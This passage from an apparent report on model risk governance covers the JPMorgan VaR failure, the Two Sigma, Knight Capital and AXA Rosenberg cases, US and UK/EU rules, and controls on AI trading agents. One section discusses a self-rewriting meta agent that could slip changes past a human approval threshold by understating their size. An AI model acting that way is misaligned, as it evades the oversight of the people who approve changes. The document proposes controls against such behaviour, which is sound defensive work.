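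JPMorgan limited the unit's value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of potential daily losses. It calculated VaR at 95% confidence, meaning that losses should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

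The unit was already developing a new VaR model because its traders believed the old one overstated their risk. The developer worked in the same unit and had never built a VaR model. With the limit under pressure, staff urged the bank's Model Review Group to finish its review. The task force found some evidence that the group sped up as a result, and concluded that it may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

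The reviewers asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a risk model's past estimates with the losses that followed, and did not examine the results closely enough. They also noted that staff had to copy data by hand between the spreadsheets the model ran on, a process they called "error prone". They still approved the model at the end of January, on condition that the unit automate the process, but nobody checked whether it did.

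The unit's measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report, but its positions had not become any safer. With plenty of room under the limit, the traders kept buying. The portfolio's net notional value, which is the face value of the contracts and not the money at risk, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

On 10 May the bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion and went back to the old model. It also restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

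When the bank re-examined the new model, it found a mistake in a spreadsheet that measured how much rates had changed. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates, but the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, dividing 0.2 by the average of 2.1 gives a change of 9.5%, while dividing by the sum of 4.2 gives 4.8%. The mistake halved each measured change it affected. The task force could not establish how much it lowered the final VaR, partly because it may not have affected every instrument. The bank had expected the new method to lower VaR a lot in any case.

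Independent validation failed first. The review group was separate from the traders, but it cut its work short to meet their deadline. A few hand-calculated examples would probably have exposed the spreadsheet error. The approval was also weak because it depended on automation but required no proof of it. The bank also skipped a limited release. Running both models side by side for three months would have taken little effort, and the bank's managers would have kept seeing the $132 million figure.

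Fixing the arithmetic would still have left a problem with the limit. When a new model halves the measured risk of the same portfolio, keeping the limit at $95 million has the same effect as doubling it to $190 million under the old model. The people who set the limit should have had to either approve that increase explicitly or cut the limit to $47.5 million.

It is also doubtful that a better VaR model would have prevented the whole loss, because the new model removed one warning and the unit was already ignoring others. According to the Senate report, the unit breached its various risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's measures had projected a possible annual loss of $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the unit dismissed the projection as "garbage".

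### What the US guidance covers

JPMorgan's failure came despite written guidance from US regulators. Nine months before the bank approved the new model, the regulators had published SR 11-7, guidance on model risk in which they told banks to have models validated independently.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller ones with unusual exposure to models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 26-2 does not cover pension funds or independent asset managers.

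The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank has to rely on its general risk management for an agent. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that sells shares when they exceed 65% of a fund is therefore probably not a model under SR 26-2, while a statistical forecast of returns is covered.

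Validation should normally come before a model's first use. The guidance accepts that an urgent business need may sometimes justify using a model before it is validated, in which case the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as caps on its use. JPMorgan's case suggests reading that exception narrowly, because the unit's urgent need was to get back under a limit and the old model was still working.

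The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. That request does not appear to have been issued by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports an FDIC request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology.

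Regulators have meanwhile been looking at agents. In October 2026, all three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they approve the systems' actions, and how they would shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. The OCC published a framework for examiners on 4 November. It suggests that a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to how fast a system changes and how much its output varies, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and most of its advice is about what a bank "may" or "could" do. It doesn't specify a number of runs or a pass mark, so a bank still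 has to set both for its own version of the 300-run test.

### What UK and EU rules require, and what the FCA found

RTS 6 is binding, unlike the American guidance, and it contains no exception for AI. The EU and UK have kept the same wording on who must authorise an algorithm, as Better Regulation's *Article 5 General methodology* shows for the EU. The firm must develop and test the algorithm beforehand, using a method that ensures it does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must also review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, and the depth of the review must match the size of the change.

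The RTS 6 rules on authorisation and most testing apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. If an agent chooses the shares and a person places the orders by hand, the agent is exempt from these testing requirements, even though its choices could lose the fund a great deal of money. For systems within the scope of RTS 6, the firm's risk function must write a validation report every year. Internal audit, if the firm has one, then checks the report, and senior management approves it. As part of this annual validation, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

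Since May 2024, UK banks that use their own models to calculate capital have also been subject to a set of principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority. These call for independent validation and a named senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework. Like SR 26-2, they do not cover independent asset managers.

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates trading firms' conduct, examined how firms follow RTS 6. The review covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, collected data, and met firms where it wanted more detail.

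Most of the firms had written procedures for releasing an algorithm and a clear definition of a material change. Many required approval from several parts of the business. Some sent every change to a senior manager whom the FCA can hold personally accountable. That makes responsibility clear, but a manager who signs twenty edits a day is unlikely to read them all. Other firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor, which seems a better use of senior people's time. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they moved it to a new market.

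Testing was less consistent. Some firms put a lot of money and expertise into simulations, used historical periods of market stress, and added new crises as they occurred. Others ran simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendor had developed the algorithm. For live releases, firms generally started with small pilot trades and watched them closely.

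The FCA also found gaps in accountability. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear ownership of important parts of the release process. Some told their boards nothing about new releases, and some had not documented who owned the pre-trade controls. Some lists of algorithms did not include who could operate them. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, while at others they questioned the developers closely before a release.

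The review gives almost no counts. "Some firms" could mean two or seven, so the review cannot show how common any weakness is, and ten firms would be a small sample even with exact numbers. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom-of-information request, disclosed that two of the firms had to give attestations, formal confirmations that they would meet the requirements. The firms also have no outside clients and so no client mandate. A pension fund cannot infer from the review that its own manager asks permission before a model change alters what a limit means, so it should ask the manager directly.

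## Keeping the running system to what was approved

An approval applies to one version of the system. Later, an engineer might adjust a parameter by hand, a vendor might replace the language model, or a server might restart with last year's code. The fund would then be trading on a version other than the approved one. The firm needs controls that prevent such changes and controls that detect any that still occur.

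### Controls on the live version

The people who build a model should be able to read the live system but not change it. They submit each change to a release program, which holds the only account that can write to the live system. The program installs a change only after two people have confirmed it, for example the engineer and a colleague who has checked that this is the version the executive approved. Urgent repairs need an exception, or staff will keep a permanent password for emergencies. The firm can issue access that expires after an hour, record every command, and have someone else review the record the next day.

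The approver signs a list of the digital fingerprints of everything in the approved version, using a key that the engineers do not have. Each time the system starts, it checks the signature and loads only what is on the list. The list has to cover the code, parameters, prompts, tool permissions, software libraries and the name of the vendor's model, because if only the code is signed, engineers can still change the system's behaviour by editing a table of parameters.

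A program belonging to the risk function should compare the live values with the approved record every day. If the record gives the penalty for risk as 1.5 and the live value is 1, the comparison will show the difference the next morning, whereas returns might not reveal it for decades. Monthly retraining legitimately changes thousands of parameters, so the retraining program should sign its output and the daily comparison should check the signature. Nobody who can edit the live system should be able to edit the approved record or the log of changes.

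The firm should also rehearse its reversal plan on a copy of the system every few months. A plan that worked in January may depend on a data feed or a vendor's model that has since disappeared.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, the New York hedge fund firm, uses models to forecast securities prices and decide what to trade for its clients. Researchers needed approval before a new model could go live. But staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters for some of the models, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025). Anyone with that access could change an approved model without seeking approval for the change.

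The SEC's order of January 2025 found that employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019 and that the firm did not address it until August 2023, almost four and a half years later. The alleged tampering ran from November 2021 to August 2023, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a summary of its civil complaint against the researcher Jian Wu. The firm therefore had about 32 months to fix the weakness before anyone is alleged to have exploited it. CFA Institute's post merges the two periods when it describes nearly four years of altered models.

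The SEC alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models that he had created or helped create. It says he told the firm that they produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Copying does harm when a firm combines forecasts. If it averages ten and the tenth secretly duplicates the first, the first forecast gets 20% of the weight instead of 10%, and the funds take bigger positions based on it than the firm intended.

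The changes cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. In October 2023 the firm had told investors that the losses were about $170 million. Other funds and accounts made over $400 million more in total than they would have without the changes, according to the January 2025 order. Even the clients who gained had taken risks that the firm had not approved. Two Sigma paid $90 million in civil penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered separation agreements that broke the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

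Wu's reported pay was $2.8 million in 2021 and $23 million in 2022. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he made the changes to inflate his pay, tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm had found them. Wu was a fugitive when the charges became public in September 2025, and no court had ruled on them. In a December 2023 court filing, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls", Mint reports. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If so, other models besides the 14 may have been running in an unapproved form.

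Restricted write access would have prevented the parameter changes, and a daily comparison would have revealed the first one within a day. Neither would have dealt with the misleading test data, which is a reason for validators to choose their own. The alleged cover-up shows why the modeller must not be able to alter the log of changes.

### Knight Capital and AXA Rosenberg

Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 began with an incomplete release. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's case summary for law students, reports that a technician installed new code on seven of the broker's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work. The eighth server still had an old function that split customers' orders into smaller ones. The function had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight later moved the code that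 counted completed shares and never retested the function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) found that Knight's system turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to a passage of the order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, the SEC (2013) announced, after losing more than $460 million on the trades.

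A two-person release might have caught the mistake. An automatic comparison of fingerprints on all eight servers would almost certainly have caught it, because one server's fingerprint would not have matched. An approval record should therefore list every machine that has to run the approved version.

At AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative investment manager, the error was in the firm's official code, so comparing the live system with that code would not have revealed it. According to the SEC's February 2011 order, programmers introduced the error in April 2007. One part of the model sent some risk figures as decimals to an optimiser designed for percentages. A 5% risk, for example, would be sent as "0.05" instead of "5" and treated as a hundredth of its true size. As a result, the model gave too little weight to some of the risks that its shares had in common.

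An employee found the error in June 2009. A senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and refused to correct it at the time. The firm fixed the code later that year but did not tell clients until April 2010. It then paid clients $217 million for their losses and paid the SEC a $25 million penalty.

Independent validators could have caught the error with one hand-calculated example. To prevent the concealment, the firm needed a register where any employee could record a suspected error and that compliance and risk staff read directly. No single executive could then have decided to hide the error from clients.

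### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the design by Ang and colleagues, a software meta agent rewrites the other agents' prompts and code, so it could tamper with the system as an engineer might. It needs a person's approval only for changes above the materiality threshold. It makes smaller changes without approval and logs each one with the evidence and reasoning for it.

The strength of this arrangement depends on who sets the threshold and who measures a change against it. The paper makes people responsible for setting the constraints on the self-improvement process, presumably including the threshold, but does not name a person or committee. It also does not explain who or what measures the size of a change. The appendix describes the components of an agent and prints two sample files, but does not mention the threshold. If the meta agent does the measuring, it can put its own change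 into production by underestimating the effect, even by mistake.

A firm that adopts the design should give both jobs to people and software outside the loop. The executive who approves material changes should set the threshold after consulting the validators. A separate program should then compare each rewrite with the approved baseline, as for any other model change. The meta agent should submit its changes to the release program through the same process engineers use.

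The list of files that the meta agent may not change also needs to include more than the investment policy statement (IPS) and its compliance instructions. It should include the code that estimates tracking error, because changing that code could loosen the 6% cap without changing the IPS. For the same reason, it should include the threshold, the comparison program, the change log and the meta agent's own permissions. Ang and colleagues suggest separating the agents' privileges and using other agents as auditors, but auditors built on the same language model as the agents they check may make the same errors.

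Even an honest and well-measured rewrite may not be an improvement. The return forecasts for shares in the March 2026 run cover three years. If the fund rebalances quarterly, the meta agent can rewrite its files 12 times before the first forecast period ends, and its rolling three-year window contains only one complete forecast outcome. The agent could easily mistake one unusual period for a systematic weakness and correct something that was not wrong. The authors accept that it will take time to find out whether the rewrites help. Until then, a cautious firm could let the meta agent propose changes but have a person approve them all, which would mean reading one set of proposals a quarter.

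### Monitoring for drift

Comparing files cannot detect every change in behaviour. A retrained model may respond differently to the same prices even if the retraining followed the approved procedure exactly. The firm therefore also has to monitor the model's decisions.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose to measure how strongly a system's decisions depend on costs. A system that tries to save money buys less of an asset when trading it becomes expensive, so costs and purchases move in opposite directions. The size of that joint movement sets an upper bound on what they call regret, meaning the loss, by the system's own objective, from acting on the costs it expected instead of those that occurred. For two assets,

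0 ≤ regret ≤ −[Cov(c₁, z₁) + Cov(c₂, z₂)],

where c is the cost of trading each asset, z is the amount that the system buys, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together.

Suppose a system buys $10 million of shares a day, divided between companies A and B. On half of the days, trading A costs 0.4% and trading B costs 0.2%, and on the other half these costs are swapped. The approved version buys $4 million of the share that costs more to trade and $6 million of the other. When a share's trading cost is 0.1 percentage points above its average, the system therefore buys $1 million less of it than average, and the reverse is true on the other days. The covariance between each share's trading cost and the amount bought is −0.1% × $1 million, or −$1,000. The two shares together give an upper bound of $2,000 a day.

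Now suppose retraining makes the system buy only $1 million of the expensive share and $9 million of the cheap one. The bound rises to $8,000. Total purchases are still $10 million a day, so a check on turnover would not detect the change. Trading costs fall from $28,000 to $22,000 a day, which looks like an improvement. But the system now gives far more weight to trading costs and less to which share is the better investment.

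The firm calculates the normal range of the measure while the approved version is running, and raises an alarm when a later value falls outside it. The firm needs only a record of costs and decisions, so it can apply the measure to a vendor's system it cannot inspect. If it can also rerun the system on invented costs with all other inputs unchanged, it can calculate regret exactly. When a system responds to costs in strict proportion, as in this example, regret is half the bound.

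The bound assumes that the system minimises a fixed objective that is linear in cost. Many portfolio optimisers do this, but an agent that weighs news stories may not be minimising anything consistent. Its covariance would still be a usable statistic, but the guarantee about regret would not apply. Rerunning an agent is also less exact, because its answer can change even when the costs have not, so each rerun would have to be repeated many times.

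A change in the market can trigger the same alarm as a change in the system. If the two costs move apart to 0.5% and 0.1%, the approved version, responding in the same proportion as before, buys $3 million and $7 million. The bound again rises to $8,000, although the system has not changed. The firm can tell the two causes apart by dividing the covariance by the variance of the costs, which measures the response to each unit of cost. This ratio quadruples after the retraining but stays the same when only the market moves.

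Aldridge and Krawciw tested the measure on synthetic data, in the simulation described earlier in which a trading system suddenly becomes six times as sensitive to costs. The version that reran the system raised the alarm after 7 periods, and the one that used only the record took 55. At one decision per trading day, those delays are about a week and a half and 11 weeks. Neither version raised a false alarm in the 100 periods before the change. Over repeated simulations, the first version took between 4 and 11 periods on average, and the second took about three times as long. These results show that a firm can compute the measure and that it responds to a large, sudden change in cost sensitivity, but not how it would perform in real markets, where costs and forecasts often move together and drift may be gradual.

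Simpler signals can do as well in some cases. In the same simulation, an alarm that goes off the third time the position is at its limit within 20 periods would have taken about 12 periods on average, at least as fast as the version that uses only the record. It works there because the drift pushed the position to its limit. In the example with A and B, no position was near a limit, so the alarm would not have gone off.

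| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of costs and decisions | A changed response to costs, even inside the limits | Changes that have nothing to do with costs |
| Turnover | A system that trades more or less than before | Different trades of the same total size |
| Overrides by staff | Behaviour that surprises experienced people | Anything that staff have stopped checking |
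| Time spent near limits | Larger or more concentrated positions | Drift well inside the limits |

A firm with few staff should start with turnover and time spent near limits, which take almost no effort to count and which a trustee can understand. The covariance measure is a sensible addition for a system that trades often, but for one that rebalances four times a year, even 7 periods would span almost two years.

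### Vendor updates

Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news and uses a vendor's model to turn each article into a list of numbers. If the vendor upgrades the model, the numbers change and the strategy's returns may change too, but every component still works as designed and no alert goes off.

The first defence is to pin the model, which means naming one dated version in every request instead of asking for the latest. Ang and colleagues pin theirs for each review cycle, and recommend that firms also retest agents on a fixed set of cases and archive the prompts, outputs and model names behind each decision. But vendors eventually retire old versions. Suppose validating a replacement takes three weeks, the limited release four and the staged full release two. The firm needs nine weeks, so a contract with 60 days' notice gives it too little time, while 90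 days leaves nearly four weeks to deal with problems.

The contract should also require the vendor to identify the exact version that produced each answer, report serious faults promptly, and keep records for as long as the manager must. Aldridge and Krawciw would add a right to rerun the vendor's system in a test environment, so the firm can calculate regret exactly. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small manager that buys access on standard terms probably cannot. It should choose a vendor whose published policy is good enough or run an open model on its own machines.

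A firm should not rely on the contract alone. It can send the rented model the same test question 100 times a day and count the answers. If the approved model recommended buying in 90% of runs, the standard error of the daily percentage is three percentage points, so a fall to 75% is five standard errors and almost certainly means something has changed.

### The annual self-assessment

For the annual self-assessment under RTS 6, a firm must produce the validation report described earlier, review its governance and approval arrangements and its business continuity plans, and remedy any deficiencies it finds. The self-assessment can test whether the daily comparison works but cannot replace it, because a year is too long to leave unauthorised changes in place.

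The reviewers could plant a harmless unapproved change in a copy of the system and measure how long it takes somebody to notice. They could also list every person and program with write access to the live system and revoke access that has no current reason. Finally, they could trace a sample of live changes back to their approvals. If 5% of changes lack an approval, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

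The review should give every known weakness an owner and a deadline, and report overdue ones to the manager's board. At Two Sigma, four annual reviews would have taken place between March 2019 and August 2023, so the weakness should have reached the board long before the alleged tampering began. The SEC also faulted Knight for not adequately reviewing whether its controls worked.

### Suspending and restarting the system

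The firm should decide in advance what will stop the system, because people deciding during an incident will be tempted to wait for more evidence. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally among its lessons for brokers. The table lists suggested conditions for stopping an investment system.

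| Event | Immediate response | What must be true before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The live version differs from the approved record | Stop all new orders | Every machine matches the record, and the firm knows who made the change |
| An order that breaches a hard limit reaches the market | Stop all new orders | The repaired check passes the full set of test orders |
| The firm's record of its holdings differs from the custodian's | Stop all new orders | The firm has explained and corrected the difference |
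| A vendor changes the model without notice | Suspend the agent and rebalance by a simple approved rule | The new model has passed the comparison and any approval it needs |
| A drift signal crosses its trigger | Reduce the permitted size of trades and investigate | The cause lies in the market, or the new behaviour has its own approval |

Aldridge and Krawciw advise against tying an automatic stop to the confidence a language model states in words, because the process that generates the text distorts it. They prefer a signal from inside the model, such as the probabilities it calculates before it writes an answer. A firm that rents its model may not be able to see these, but it can measure how often repeated runs disagree instead.

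Suspending the system should stop new trades but not sell the portfolio. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does. A pension fund that rebalances every quarter loses little by waiting a week, so it can use a sensitive trigger. Suspending a system that adjusts a hedge every hour can leave the fund exposed within a day, so staff need a simple substitute, approved and tested beforehand. The firm should also stop every server before it restores old code on any of them, which would have kept Knight from making its losses worse.

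The person who restarts the system should not be the one who built it or whose bonus depends on its trading. Like any other material change, the repair needs approval and a staged release, even if the firm loses money while it waits.

If the system is probabilistic, the engineers may not be able to reproduce the fault. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing again. If the system has to restart before anyone has explained the fault, the risk function should assume it will recur and set the limit on orders low enough that the fund could afford the resulting loss.
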